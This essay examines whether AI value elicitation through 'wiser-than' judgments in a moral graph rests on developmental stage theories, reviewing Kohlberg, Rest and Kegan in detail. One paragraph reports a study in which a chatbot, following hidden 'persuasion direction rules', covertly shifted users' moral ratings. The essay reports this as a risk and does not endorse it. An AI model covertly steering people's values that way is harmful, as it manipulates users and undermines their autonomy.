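# Do Judgments That One Value Is Wiser Presuppose a Theory of Moral Development?

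## Wiser values and stages of moral development

Value elicitation gathers people's values to guide an AI system. Some methods ask people which of two values is wiser. Psychologists who study moral development make comparisons that look similar. Since the 1930s, several have described moral maturity as a sequence of stages that people pass through in a fixed order, and have treated the later stages as better. Critics have long objected that these sequences rank the morality of one gender or culture above others. If ordinary judgments about wisdom depend on such a sequence, these objections may also apply to AI systems that learn from those judgments.

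Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, illustrate their method with a short story written by a language model. In the story, a person used to follow the Bible exactly in every decision, then had an experience that changed their mind. A participant reads the story and judges whether the person has become wiser. Many of these "wiser-than" judgments make up a moral graph, a network in which an arrow means that people judged one value wiser than another in a given context.

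The trial of the method, with 500 Americans, produced a similar story. One scenario asked how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion would be murder. A chatbot interviewed the participant and wrote a values card titled "Religious Adherence". A values card briefly states a value as a list of things a person attends to when choosing. The winning value in that branch of the finished graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which directs ChatGPT to the user's personal relationship with their faith and to their personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success because the winning value is less ideological. A developmental psychologist might notice instead that the ranking places conscience above adherence.

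Two participants might both answer yes to the Bible story for different reasons. One thinks the new value explains what mattered in the old one. Perhaps the person followed the Bible in order to treat other people with love, and now sees this clearly enough to attend to it directly. This is the kind of reason the designers intend. They say a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there, for example because A clarified what was really important about B or balanced it with other important values. The other participant says yes because the person has stopped obeying and begun to judge independently, which a stage theory may call growth.

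*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the same trial, which the institute ran, stresses that the question is whether someone became wiser, not which value the participant likes more. That wording may exclude mere preference, but it cannot distinguish voters who see wisdom as clarification from those who see it as growth in independence. The graph cannot distinguish them either, because each entry holds a context and two values but not the voter's reason.

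Some people do reason from growth in this way. In a blog post, Kroeker (2026) compares taking right and wrong from the Ten Commandments to an early stage of childhood, in which a child leaves the cookie alone out of obedience and fear of punishment. Kroeker considers reasoning beyond external instructions morally superior. A participant with this outlook could answer yes to the Bible story before learning what the person's new value is. We can't tell from a single blog post how common such participants are.

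### What a stage theory claims

A stage theory holds that people pass through distinct forms of thinking in a fixed order, each reorganising the one before. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who developed the idea mainly for children's logical and scientific reasoning, set demanding criteria for a stage. Everyone must go through the stages in the same order, without skipping any. Each stage must be a structured whole, meaning that a person's thinking is a single system that keeps the same form from problem to problem. Each stage must also preserve the previous way of thinking in a reorganised form.

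Absorption is the least obvious of these. *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) gives an example. A person who takes moral guidance from their immediate social group comes to see that everyone else is probably doing the same, and that this way of thinking is therefore limited. At the next stage, they take the perspective of the social system as a whole, in which their own group still counts, but as one among many.

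Piaget found only two somewhat cohesive systems of moral thought rather than a full set of stages, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*. Snarey and Samuelson (2014) describe both in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*. Heteronomous morality rests on one-sided respect for authorities and equates fairness with conformity to their "sacred" rules. Autonomous morality rests on mutual respect among equals and gives weight to intentions as well as consequences. The Bible story clearly resembles this account, although Piaget was describing children, not devout adults. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg later extended the scheme to six stages in three levels, which run from self-interest (preconventional), through the expectations and laws of one's group (conventional), to principles that could justify or criticise those laws (postconventional).

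Scholars disagree about whether moral thinking passes Piaget's tests. Snarey and Samuelson conclude from several reviews of the research that Kohlberg's stages are structured wholes and change in an invariant sequence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that most people score at two adjacent stages, and sometimes at three, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a structured whole. It also suggests that Kohlberg's theory could keep most of its value without the strict tests.

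Stage theories and the moral graph are most alike in their test of absorption. A later stage incorporates what the earlier one contained, and a wiser value, as defined above, leaves a person with no further need of the old one. But a wiser-than judgment compares two values in one context, while a stage theory needs an order that holds across people and topics. A single person's change of mind about the Bible cannot establish that order. Any number of such changes could be real improvements without forming a sequence.

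Stage theories of morality usually make two claims that need separate support: a descriptive claim that people change in a particular order, and a normative claim that later stages are better. A stage sequence combined with the normative claim is a developmental ladder. The order alone does not show that later stages are better. Bodies also age in a fairly regular order, and nobody takes this as a reason to prefer old age. Boom and colleagues accordingly regard studies of the order in which stages appear as mostly irrelevant to whether the stages form a hierarchy.

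Kohlberg claimed, as Lapsley reports in *Kohlberg theory overview*, that children's ways of forming moral knowledge vary lawfully as they develop and that these ways can be appraised along a continuum of adequacy. The Holocaust had moved him deeply, and he wanted a theory that offered grounds for opposing genocidal ideologies, which a mere description of how people change would not have provided. The title of his 1971 paper, "From Is to Ought", goes on to promise a way to commit the naturalistic fallacy (roughly, inferring what is good from what is natural) and get away with it. But he did not think that data alone could justify that inference. Kohlberg and Power, in *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, write that philosophical analysis of the concept of moral development must come before empirical inquiry, whose results can then confirm, revise or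 enrich the initial assumptions.

A participant who judges one value wiser than another could accept the normative claim that moving from obedience to independent judgment is an improvement, without accepting the descriptive claim that everyone makes this move. The moral graph's designers also do not rely on a description of normal development. Meaning Labs' *Human Moral Learning*, a set of notes on several philosophers' accounts of how values improve, offers an idealised model and sets aside actual human behaviour, which it treats as messier. Evidence about the order in which people change would therefore do little to settle whether wiser-than judgments are sound.

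### Structure and content

Stage theorists say they rank how a person reasons (structure), not the conclusion or value the person holds (content). Boom and colleagues, for example, drew statements from Kohlberg's scoring manual about whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save a life. One set gave nine reasons for stealing it and another gave nine reasons against, and each set ran from Stage 1 to Stage 5, including the steps between stages. Reasoning at any of these stages can therefore support either decision.

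The Bible story describes the content of the old value but gives almost no information about the structure of the reasoning behind it. A person might follow scripture exactly because they fear punishment, because their congregation expects it, or, less commonly, because they have concluded that its commands protect human dignity. Kohlberg would place these people at three different levels, but the story doesn't include enough detail to tell them apart. A participant who answers yes simply because the person moved away from the Bible is ranking content, which stage theory, properly applied, does not justify.

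Values cards can also leave the reasoning behind a value unclear. The "Religious Adherence" card includes feelings of loyalty and the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs, but those consequences could be punishment or harm to other people. So if value elicitation does involve a ladder of moral stages, it is likely a crude one that treats obedience, loyalty or tradition as a sign of a low stage, whatever the reasoning behind it.

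### Where a hidden criterion can sit

A ladder of moral stages could affect the results without anyone mentioning it. It would then be a hidden criterion, meaning a standard that determines a judgment without being stated in the judge's instructions or by the judge. Such a criterion could enter through the designers' instructions, the materials shown to judges, or the judges' own idea of wisdom.

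Participants never see most of the designers' instructions, which include their definitions and their prompts for language models. The Meaning Alignment Institute treats an answer such as "Talk to the local religious leader" as more of a rule than a value. Its chatbot looks for the reason beneath the rule, perhaps that the girl should have wise mentors in her life. This is not a claim that rule-following is immature, but the procedure has rule-followers translate their rules into something else, and a person for whom obedience to God is the whole point may feel that the chatbot has changed the subject. The filter does not catch every rule, as the "Religious Adherence" card shows.

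The main materials are the transition stories, short first-person accounts of someone who moves from one value to another, which the language model GPT-4 wrote for the trial. The designers prompted it to explain what both values were really about and what the person had clarified about the old one, and they shaped the stories to imply a gain in wisdom. If GPT-4 has learned the familiar plot in which growing up means leaving obedience behind, it could use that plot without being asked to. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of model bias and call for more work on how much a convincing story can sway participants.

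One experiment gives some reason to take that risk seriously. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot was prompted to ask users for the reasons behind their moral ratings, then offer further considerations according to preset "persuasion direction rules". It was instructed never to tell users outright to raise or lower a rating. A user could give sincere reasons for a new rating even though the prompt had determined the direction of the change. The moral graph's designers, by contrast, have not chosen a winning value in advance, so a comparable effect there would have to arise by accident.

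Even with perfect instructions and neutral stories, judges would still have their own ideas of wisdom. Kroeker's comparison of scripture with childhood obedience is one such idea, and anyone who holds it can use it when judging which value is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that their stories make it more likely, but do not guarantee, that participants mean by "wiser" what the designers mean.

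### Presupposing a ladder and agreeing with one

A judgment that one value is wiser presupposes a theory of moral stages if the judge would have no reason for it without believing that later stages are better. If the verdict matches the theory's ranking but rests on reasons that would hold without that belief, the judgment merely agrees with the theory. An observer who sees only the verdict cannot tell which is the case.

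Reversing the Bible story shows the difference. A person used to rely on their own judgment in every decision, had an experience that changed their mind, and now follows the Bible exactly, having found in it what they had been looking for when they relied on their own judgment. A participant who looks for clarification can judge the later value wiser in this story too, but one who counts independence as growth cannot.

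The sorting task of Boom and colleagues shows that agreement can arise easily but settles little. They asked 749 students, 553 at university in the Netherlands and 196 at high school in Russia, to sort the statements from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action. Although the instructions did not mention stages, the ordering that best fitted the university students' answers followed Kohlberg's stages up to Stage 4, where upholding law and social order decides what is right. Among the high school students it followed them only up to Stage 3, where the expectations of people close to oneself decide. Individual rankings were much less orderly than the averages. The mean correlation between a student's ranking and Kohlberg's was 0.59 in one Dutch group and 0.34 among the youngest Russians, and only two of the 749 students gave identical rankings for all three sets of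 statements.

Boom and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people have criticised and outgrown the lower forms of reasoning and so recognise their defects. If they are right, the judges have themselves moved up something like a ladder of moral development. But many of the lowest statements appeal to reward and punishment, which are poor moral reasons on almost any view. A student needs no theory of development to rank them near the bottom, so the results fit either account. The pattern also does not hold at the most contentious step of the ladder, since even the university students did not reliably place Stage 5, which appeals to rights and a social contract, above Stage 4.

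Two questions therefore need answers. Do judgments that one value is wiser than another depend on a ladder of moral development? And do the known critiques of ladders, that they mistake one gender's or one culture's ideal for maturity, then apply to value elicitation? Answering the first question may not settle the second. If the arrows of a moral graph keep pointing away from obedience and loyalty for reasons unrelated to stages, people who live by those values still end up at the bottom. They would then have to object to the ranking itself, because it would not rest on a theory of development.

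## Kohlberg: later stages as better moral reasoning

Kohlberg argued more fully than any other stage theorist that later moral thinking is better. His opponents were the many social scientists who held that moral development means absorbing the rules of one's culture, and that nobody can rank one culture's rules above another's. Crysdale (1987) reviews his reply in *From "Is" to "Ought"*. Kohlberg accepted that cultures hold different values but argued that we can still judge between them. He pointed out that when the American Anthropological Association pleaded for tolerance because no principle holds everywhere, it was treating tolerance as a principle that does. He thought that children work out moral ideas for themselves as they deal with other people, and that these ideas improve.

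### Six kinds of answer to one dilemma

Kohlberg told people short stories with no easy solution and asked what the main character should do, and why. In the best-known story, which the textbook chapter *Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Development* reprints, a woman is dying of cancer and one drug might save her. The druggist who discovered it paid $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000, and the druggist won't lower the price or let him pay the rest later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done that.

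Here are simplified reasons on both sides at each stage, which fit the definitions in Snarey and Samuelson:

| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Obeying rules and avoiding penalties | Heinz will get into trouble if he lets his wife die | Stealing is against the rules, and he will go to prison |
| 2. Exchange | Serving one's own interests, often through a fair deal | He needs her, and she would do the same for him | Prison would cost him more than he gains |
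| 3. Good relations | Being the person that others close to you expect | A good husband would not stand by | His family would be ashamed to have a thief among them |
| 4. Social system | Doing one's duty and keeping society going | He took on a duty to his wife when he married | If desperate people ignored the law, nobody could rely on it |
| 5. Rights and social contract | Protecting rights that any society should uphold | The right to life comes before the right to property | Fair procedures protect everyone's rights, and theft weakens them |
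| 6. Universal principles | Treating every person as an end, never merely as a means | Anyone would accept this choice, whichever role they had to play | Other patients may need the drug as much, and their lives count equally |

Stages 1 and 2 are preconventional, 3 and 4 conventional, and 5 and 6 postconventional. At each step the person takes more points of view into account. Someone at Stage 1 does not realise that other people's interests may differ from their own. At Stage 2 they realise this but can reconcile the interests only by trading. At Stage 3 they can look at a relationship as a third person would, and at Stage 4 they look at it from the position of society as a whole. At Stage 5 they can ask what kind of society people would freely join.

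Kohlberg found it harder to separate verdicts from reasoning at the highest stage, Stage 6. He wanted a principle that would settle what anyone should choose, without conflict or inconsistency. If everyone who reasons at Stage 6 must therefore reach the same verdict about Heinz, then anyone who disagrees is not reasoning at Stage 6, and the theory ranks what people conclude as well as how they reason.

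### The interview and the twenty-year study

Kohlberg's research tool was the Moral Judgment Interview. The interviewer presents dilemmas and keeps asking for reasons, and a trained scorer then compares the answers with a manual. Boom and colleagues describe the final manual, which contains more than 500 model judgments, each assigned to a stage. The scorer first classifies the content of an answer, such as whether the speaker favours stealing and whether they appeal to law or to the value of life. The scorer then looks for the model judgment that matches the reasoning. This order is meant to stop scorers from giving a high stage to any answer they agree with.

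Kohlberg's original study compared boys of different ages at one time. This could not show that individuals move through the stages in order, because the 16-year-olds may never have thought as the 10-year-olds did. In *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues therefore followed 58 of the boys, aged 10, 13 or 16 at the start, for twenty years, interviewing them every three or four years. They found that nobody skipped a stage, and that only about one repeat interview in twenty showed a step backwards, which they attributed to scoring error. A small minority reached postconventional reasoning.

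This is good evidence that people who give these kinds of answers tend to acquire them in this order. Its independence is less certain, because Kohlberg and his colleagues had revised the scoring along the way. Under an earlier version, some people seemed to fall back after reaching Stage 4. Kohlberg explained the dip by adding a "Stage 4½", a passing phase of relativism. According to Boom and colleagues, a complete revision of the manual then separated form from content more strictly, and Kohlberg's group held that the dip no longer needed explaining. The revision may well have corrected a real error, but a measure revised partly because it gave results out of order supports that order less strongly than one fixed in advance. When Boom and colleagues asked students to sort moral statements, they also found a dip between Stages 4 and 5, which they did not explain.

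Crysdale reports that when Kohlberg revised his theory, he stopped treating Stage 6 as an established stage because of philosophical criticism and a lack of empirical evidence, but kept it as a speculative ideal. Stage 5 is rare too. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, call this an especially serious problem because Kohlberg had defined the whole sequence from the perspective of Stages 5 and 6. A researcher who calls Stage 3 incomplete needs some idea of what it lacks, and Kohlberg took that idea from stages that hardly anyone in his studies reached.

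### The argument that later stages are more adequate

Kohlberg made his main argument for the normative claim in "From Is to Ought" (1971). He starts from the features that he thinks make a judgment moral. A moral judgment is prescriptive, meaning it states what someone ought to do regardless of what they want or what is customary. It is also universalisable, meaning it applies to anyone in the same position. He then argues that people meet these standards more fully as they develop. A young child may judge the worth of a person's life partly by their wealth or status. An older child may value the lives of family and friends for their own sake, but have little to say about strangers. Only someone who reasons from principles values every life equally. Kohlberg concludes that later judgments are more fully moral, by standards that belong to the idea of morality itself.

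Kohlberg also argues that each stage can settle practical conflicts that the one before it leaves open. Suppose Heinz wants to be a good husband, and the druggist wants to be a good father and needs the money for his children. Someone at Stage 3 can sympathise with both men but can't choose between them. Someone at Stage 4 can choose by appealing to the law, which binds both men regardless of their personal ties. But a person who treats the law as the final authority has no basis for criticising an unfair law. Someone at Stage 5 can ask whether people would have agreed to such a law if they had been free to refuse it.

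Kohlberg thought that this process ends in justice. His test for a fully adequate decision is whether everyone affected could accept it without knowing which role they would have. In "The Claim to Moral Adequacy of a Highest Stage" (1973) he applied the test to the Heinz dilemma. The druggist can no longer insist on his property if he imagines that he might be the dying woman, but she can still insist on her life if she imagines that she might be the druggist, because losing a dose of the drug is much less serious than dying. The test resembles that of the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it.

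### What philosophers made of it

The philosopher William Alston replied that being prescriptive does not favour justice in particular. In a passage that Crysdale quotes, he argued that a judgment based on a principle of racial destiny can be just as prescriptive. The example is awkward for Kohlberg, who developed his theory in response to Nazism. Kohlberg can answer that no one would accept such a principle without knowing which race they would belong to. That answer is convincing, but it relies on the exchange of roles, which is already an idea about fairness. Someone who doubts that fairness is central to morality has no reason to accept the test.

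Crysdale adds that judgments at every stage look complete to the people who make them. A person at Stage 4 tells everyone what they ought to do, but "everyone" means all the members of that person's social world. That world grows from stage to stage. Kohlberg would regard this growth as the improvement, and in many cases it is hard to disagree with him. But the claim that a wider view is always better is a moral claim, and some people reject it, though they may understand the wider view perfectly well. They think a parent or a member of a congregation has obligations that an impartial observer would not recognise.

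Kohlberg sometimes fell back on the weaker defence that no philosopher had proposed a satisfactory alternative to justice as a universal principle. Crysdale objects that this overlooks whole traditions, including Christian moral philosophy centred on love. The British philosopher R. S. Peters similarly thought that Kohlberg had mistaken one kind of morality for the whole of morality and had left too little room for habit and for virtues such as courage. Non-Kantian philosophers also disliked being told that psychological findings counted against their theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kohlberg's results seemed to validate Kant's ethics while disconfirming utilitarianism and virtue theory.

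A further objection is that good moral judgment may not depend on a highest principle. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, describe the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's experience on a US commission that wrote guidelines for research on human subjects. The eleven commissioners could agree about particular cases, but not about the abstract principles that justified their verdicts. Toulmin concluded that people build up a shared morality much as judges build up common law, by settling cases and comparing new ones with them. If he is right, a group can agree that one choice is better than another without sharing a theory of why, and participants in the moral graph trial may be doing this when they agree that one value is wiser.

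The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas partly agreed with Kohlberg. He treated Kohlberg's theory as a reconstruction of what people already know how to do when they reason about right and wrong, much as a grammar reconstructs what speakers already know about their language. Researchers can test such a reconstruction by finding out whether people recognise it, which is how Boom and colleagues justify their sorting task. But Habermas thought that the people affected would have to talk to each other to establish what everyone would accept, and that one person could not establish this by imagining each role in turn.

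In their 1983 restatement, Kohlberg, Charles Levine and Alexandra Hewer scaled back their claims. According to Crysdale, Kohlberg now held that evidence could complement his philosophical claims but not prove them. Evidence that people do not move through the stages in order would still count against the theory.

These objections weaken the claim about a highest stage much more than the comparison of neighbouring stages. Someone can agree that asking whether a law is fair improves on always obeying it without having a view about what the best possible moral reasoning would be. But someone who makes only this comparison has not yet relied on a sequence of developmental stages.

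### When people rank moral reasons themselves

Kohlberg and his students also asked whether ordinary people see later stages as better. These studies are the closest the psychological literature comes to examining wiser-than judgments. Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg (1969) gave children moral dilemmas, along with advice written to represent different stages. The children tended to prefer advice above their own stage to advice below it, although they found the higher advice harder to understand.

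Later experiments produced a similar pattern, according to Boom and colleagues' survey. People rejected reasoning below their own stage and preferred reasoning above it, but could accurately paraphrase statements only up to one stage above their own. Rest (1973) also asked 47 people to rank statements from all six stages and got no clear positive result, which Boom and colleagues attribute to the small sample. Walker, de Vries and Bichard (1984) suspected that people might simply be choosing the more complicated language, so they controlled for the difficulty of the wording and presented statements in pairs, as the moral graph does with values. Participants still valued the higher-stage statements more.

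Most of the 749 students who did Boom and colleagues' sorting task also took a separate test of moral development, and the rankings of those who scored higher agreed more closely with Kohlberg's. The average correlation between a student's ranking and Kohlberg's was 0.33 for those who scored around Stage 2 to 3, 0.48 for those around Stage 3, and a little over 0.6 for those between Stages 3 and 4. Students could usually order the statements below their own level but put those above it in no consistent order, which fits the idea that they had outgrown the lower ones.

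If people usually prefer the highest stage they understand, a follower of Kohlberg could apply to moral reasons John Stuart Mill's argument that the best judges of two pleasures are those who know both. People at Stage 4 understand Stage 3, but many people at Stage 3 do not understand Stage 4. If those who understand both nearly always prefer Stage 4, their preference deserves some weight. It is at least evidence against the idea that the ranking is only the opinion of Kohlberg and his scorers.

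People's preference for the highest stage they understand does not prove that later reasoning is better. Someone may have learned at school or university that educated people talk about society and rights, and so choose those statements as the wise ones. People who understand an argument may also prefer it because they are proud of understanding it. Walker and colleagues ruled out difficult wording, but a statement in simple words can still contain a sophisticated idea. Circularity is also a problem, because a researcher must determine people's stage and level of understanding before showing this preference, and Walker and colleagues used Kohlberg's manual for both. Boom and colleagues declined to follow them because the procedure assumes the sequence it is supposed to test.

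One result from the younger Russian students shows how a statement's content can interfere with ranking by stage. Among the reasons against stealing, they ranked the Stage 3 statement far out of order. It was the only statement in the task that appealed to authority and important people, and Boom and colleagues suspect that the students were responding to this appeal instead of the level of reasoning. If a mention of authority can disturb the ranking of statements taken from Kohlberg's own manual, a mention of obedience could sway judgments about values cards, which were not written to isolate a stage.

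### From stages to schemas

The American psychologist James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test as a quicker way to measure moral judgment. It presents dilemmas like Heinz's, followed by a list of considerations, such as whether a community's laws are going to be upheld. The participant rates how important each consideration is and ranks the most important ones. The items are deliberately fragmentary. Rest and colleagues explain in their 2000 article that an item contains just enough of an argument to be understandable, and the participant has to fill in the rest from ideas they already have. Someone who has never thought about the fairness of laws will find little meaning in an item on that subject and give it a low rating. Kohlberg doubted that mere ratings could provide good evidence, and teased researchers who used the test by comparing it with alchemy.

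Rest's group had a serious reason for preferring ratings to interviews. Psychologists have found that people can report what they concluded much better than how they reached the conclusion. An interviewer who credits only reasons a person can explain will therefore underestimate people who recognise a good argument but cannot construct one. Rest and colleagues also remark that, in Kohlberg's reports, the people he interviewed sounded like Rawls. Anyone who asked participants in the moral graph trial why they had judged one value wiser would also have to rely on what the participants could explain. They might answer sincerely and still leave out the feature of the story that had decided their judgment.

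By 1999 the group had replaced Kohlberg's stages with three schemas, general structures of knowledge in long-term memory that people use to interpret new situations. Someone who uses the Personal Interest schema, which combines Stages 2 and 3, considers what each person in the story stands to gain or lose, including people they care about. The Maintaining Norms schema derives from Stage 4, and people who use it look to established rules and authorities to hold society together. People who use the Postconventional schema, which replaces Stages 5 and 6, base obligations on ideals that others can share and criticize.

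A person can use all three ways of thinking. Kohlberg pictured development as a staircase, but Rest and colleagues picture it as a gradual change in how often a person relies on each one. They also treat similarity between cultures as a question for research, whereas Kohlberg made universality part of his definition of a stage. They no longer require Stage 6 or any one philosopher's account of justice, so utilitarians, libertarians and communitarians can all count as postconventional.

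Rest and colleagues kept the ranking, stating that "higher is better" in a philosophical sense and that the Postconventional schema is more advanced than Maintaining Norms in the same sense. Their reason is a weaker version of Kohlberg's. Both schemas offer ways for strangers to cooperate, but a person who uses Maintaining Norms can defend a rule only by pointing out that it exists. A postconventional thinker can give reasons that people outside the established order might accept, and can change the rule if the reasons turn out to be bad.

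These definitions apply to the Bible story. Rest and colleagues place appeals to the established will of God under Maintaining Norms. They exclude fundamentalist and orthodox religious ethics from the Postconventional schema because their followers deny that their version of God's will is open to scrutiny. Someone who obeys scripture and regards questioning it as a sin therefore ranks below someone who has begun to question it. Kohlberg's scorers were supposed to set a person's beliefs aside, but in the revised theory openness to criticism is part of the higher schema. A participant who judged the questioner wiser for being more open would be applying something close to that schema's central criterion, perhaps without knowing the theory exists.

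Plenty of evidence indicates that the test measures something real. In large mixed samples, education level accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. A review of about a dozen studies found large gains between the first and last years of a liberal arts degree. Classes in which students discuss moral dilemmas produced moderate gains, with an average effect size of 0.41, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups. One review found statistically significant links between scores and behaviour or professional decisions on 32 of 47 measures.

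None of this shows that higher scores are morally better. Scores would rise with education whether it improved people's moral reasoning or taught them which considerations educated people regard as important. The links with behaviour are better evidence, but only for someone who already agrees about which behaviour is good. Preference also does not simply follow understanding. Scores on the test correlate with measures of moral comprehension at between 0.6 and 0.7, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some people may understand postconventional arguments and still not find them the most important. A follower of Kohlberg has to explain what those people have missed, and the argument from adequacy can explain it only to someone who already accepts its standards.

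### Everyday reasoning

Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton (2005) proposed replacing Kohlberg's approach. They argued that his interview shows how people reason about unfamiliar, hypothetical problems when they want to make a good impression, and that people reason differently about their own lives. In the studies they drew on, the same person often gave lower-stage reasons about a business deal or about driving after drinking than about the Heinz dilemma. On their account, people keep earlier ways of thinking as they add new ones, and choose among them to suit the situation and often their own interests.

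Gibbs (2006) replied that the proposal was "at best premature". Like many of Kohlberg's successors, he agreed that Kohlberg's model is inadequate, but he thought researchers should first take account of improvements such as Rest's schemas. The evidence from everyday life is less damaging to the schema theory, which predicts that people mix several ways of thinking. It is also less damaging to the normative claim than it may seem. If someone reasons well about the Heinz dilemma but badly about drinking and driving, that does not show that the two kinds of reasoning are equally good, because the person may be making excuses in the second case.

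The variation does make it harder to treat a person as being at one stage. If people choose their reasons to suit the occasion, a judge in the moral graph trial might favour independence in a story about abortion and loyalty in one about caring for a parent. We could not reliably predict either choice from how that judge reasons about the Heinz dilemma.

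## Kegan: maturity as a change in how a person holds values

Kohlberg ranked the reasons people give for moral decisions. Robert Kegan, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, uses a broader ranking, based on how much of their own thinking people can step back from and examine. On his account, two people can hold the same value while one of them is more mature, because she can question it and decide what to do with it. If this is what people mean when they call a change of values wise, their judgments may depend on a ranking of maturity that favours no particular value.

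### Subject and object

Kegan calls "object" anything in people's minds that they can reflect on, take responsibility for and control, and "subject" whatever they think with and so cannot inspect. Bachkirova, in *Psychological Development in Adulthood and Coaching*, gives culture as an example, because people see the world through the norms they grew up with and take those norms as given. Someone who moves abroad may discover that what she took for good manners is a local custom. The custom has then moved from subject to object, and though she may still follow it, she can now decide when to.

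Berger, in *Using the Subject-Object Interview to Promote and Assess Self-Authorship*, describes a much larger shift, in which a person's whole way of making sense of the world gradually becomes visible to them. Kegan calls the stages between these larger shifts orders of mind. There are five, after a starting point in infancy. This table draws on Berger and on a literature review by the blogger srconstantin:

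| Order of mind | What governs the person (subject) | What the person can examine (object) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Impulsive | Impulses | Reflexes, sensations and movements |
| 2. Instrumental | Needs and wishes | Impulses |
| 3. Socialized | Relationships and other people's expectations | Needs and wishes |
| 4. Self-authoring | A system of values and standards of one's own | Relationships and other people's expectations |
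| 5. Self-transforming | The interplay between different systems | One's own system |

Whatever governs a person at one order becomes something they can examine at the next. A toddler acts on impulse. An older child at order 2 can hold back an impulse when doing so gets her something she wants more, but she cannot yet consider other people's points of view together with her own. Teenagers usually begin to reach order 3 when they put a friendship ahead of their short-term interests. Some adults remain at order 2, but Kegan's account of adulthood is mostly about the last three orders.

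### One loyalty at three orders

Suppose a woman's father raised her in his church, and she still attends every Sunday out of loyalty to him and his faith.

With a socialized mind, she experiences the expectations of her father and the congregation as part of who she is. When she thinks about missing a service, she feels like a bad daughter, and she cannot treat that feeling as one consideration among several. If her husband, whom she also trusts, wants her at home on Sundays, she will struggle to choose because she has no standard of her own for weighing his wishes against theirs.

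With a self-authoring mind, she has examined what her father expects and worked out what she thinks loyalty and faith require. She may keep all of his practices, but she can also tell him he is wrong about something and bear his disappointment without concluding that she has betrayed him.

With a self-transforming mind, she still has her own account of what it means to be faithful, but she expects it to be incomplete. She may once have thought she had outgrown her father's unquestioning devotion, but now she may see in it a side of faith that she had missed.

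An observer in the next pew would see no difference. Her leaving the church wouldn't settle the matter either. If she gave up her father's religion because her new friends found it embarrassing, she would have exchanged one set of expectations for another, and she could still be at order 3. The Bible story therefore has too little detail for Kegan's ranking, as it did for Kohlberg's.

The way someone holds a value can be at odds with the value itself. Mike, a student described in Ignelzi (2000), *Meaning-Making in the Learning and Teaching Process*, valued independence but had taken that value wholesale from an authority. He was training to work with students, called himself a follower of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, and believed in helping people solve their own problems. He said the theories he had learned had become almost innate. Ignelzi places him at order 3 because he had adopted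 them uncritically.

The strongest case for Kegan's ladder is that a secular liberal and an orthodox believer can each hold their convictions at any of the three adult orders, so neither culture starts with an advantage. Rest's Postconventional schema, by contrast, excludes orthodox religious ethics by definition.

### Why a later order might be better

Kegan defends the ranking by arguing that people who can see more of what drives them have more choices, because nobody can change what they do not recognise. He also argues that later orders suit the demands of modern life. In an interview with EVOLVE, he calls maturity a relative term. A teenager who develops a socialized mind is growing up, but a parent with the same kind of mind may be unable to refuse a child anything. He adds that a socialized mind would be enough in a traditional society with one clear model of adulthood, but that modern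 adults have to judge between competing models.

The argument from modern life makes the ranking depend on circumstances. If the woman's family, friends and employer all belong to her father's church, she may rarely meet a conflict that requires order 4. The argument about choice applies everywhere, but it shows only that she could do more at a later order, and she might still choose badly. Kegan and his colleague Lisa Lahey accept this in *Immunity to Change* (2009). They write that a self-authoring leader's plan may be excellent or full of blind spots, and that such a leader tends to filter out information the plan does not require. A person can therefore advance by an order and make a worse decision. People who call someone wiser presumably care about that person's decisions too.

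### The Subject-Object Interview

Kegan's group measures orders of mind with the Subject-Object Interview, which takes 60 to 90 minutes. Participants choose recent experiences to talk about, and the interviewer keeps asking what was most important, hardest and most at risk. Berger explains that people tend to answer the early questions with more of the story, and only later reveal how they make sense of it. The interviewer also has to push them to the edge of their understanding. Self-authoring people still have a socialized side, and a scorer who heard only that side would place them too low.

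A trained scorer then reads the transcript to see what the person takes responsibility for and whose perspective they can take. The scorer is supposed to ignore whether the person is right about the boss or the marriage. There are four steps between each order and the next, which gives Bachkirova's total of 21 possible scores.

srconstantin reports that scorers in a study of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, agreed 63 per cent of the time on average. Researchers who use the sentence-completion test of the American psychologist Jane Loevinger generally expect 85 per cent agreement, according to *A Response to an Examination of the STAGES Scoring System*. The figures are not strictly comparable, because scorers agree less often when they have more scores to choose from. If the West Point scorers usually differed by one small step, the disagreement matters little for comparing groups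 but more for assessing an individual.

Researchers have also tried the interview with 18 participants in Japan. *Modification and development of Japanese version of subject-object interview* reports that three scorers could generally apply the scoring standard, with some difficulty. A sample this small can show that the interview is usable in Japan, but not that its scores mean the same thing there.

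Kegan and his colleagues interviewed a group of graduate students every year for four years. Ignelzi reports that most began at order 3 or between orders 3 and 4, and ended between those orders or at order 4. The West Point cadets also advanced during their studies, and their order in the final year correlated at 0.41 with their grade for military development. In a study of 67 executives, those at later orders were older and performed better as leaders.

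People seem to score higher as they gain education and experience. But students may also learn to talk about themselves in the way that scorers reward, and a leader's evaluators may like independence. The evidence for a fixed sequence is weaker for Kegan's stages than for Kohlberg's. srconstantin looked for studies of whether people skip Kegan's stages or fall back, and found none.

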